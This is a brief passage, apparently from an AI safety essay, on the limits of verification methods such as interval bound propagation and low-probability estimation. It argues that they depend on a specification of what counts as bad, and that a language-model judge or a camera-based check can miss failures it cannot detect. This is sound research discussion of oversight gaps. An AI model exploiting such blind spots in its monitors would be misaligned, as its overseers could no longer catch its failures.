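Pointing out that anyone can read the weights doesn't help the defender either, because the weights are the internal cause of everything the model would do.

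A better reply is that these methods still need something to define what counts as bad. Interval bound propagation needs a box of inputs and a correct label for every input in it, and low-probability estimation needs a formal test C. For harder cases, Wu and Hilton suggest asking another language model whether a piece of code contains bugs and using its verdict as C. The resulting estimate would cover code that nobody has seen, but it would still miss any bug the model could not recognize. Developers trying to elicit latent knowledge would face the same problem, since a bound on how often the camera shows a missing diamond wouldn't limit how often a thief takes it undetected.
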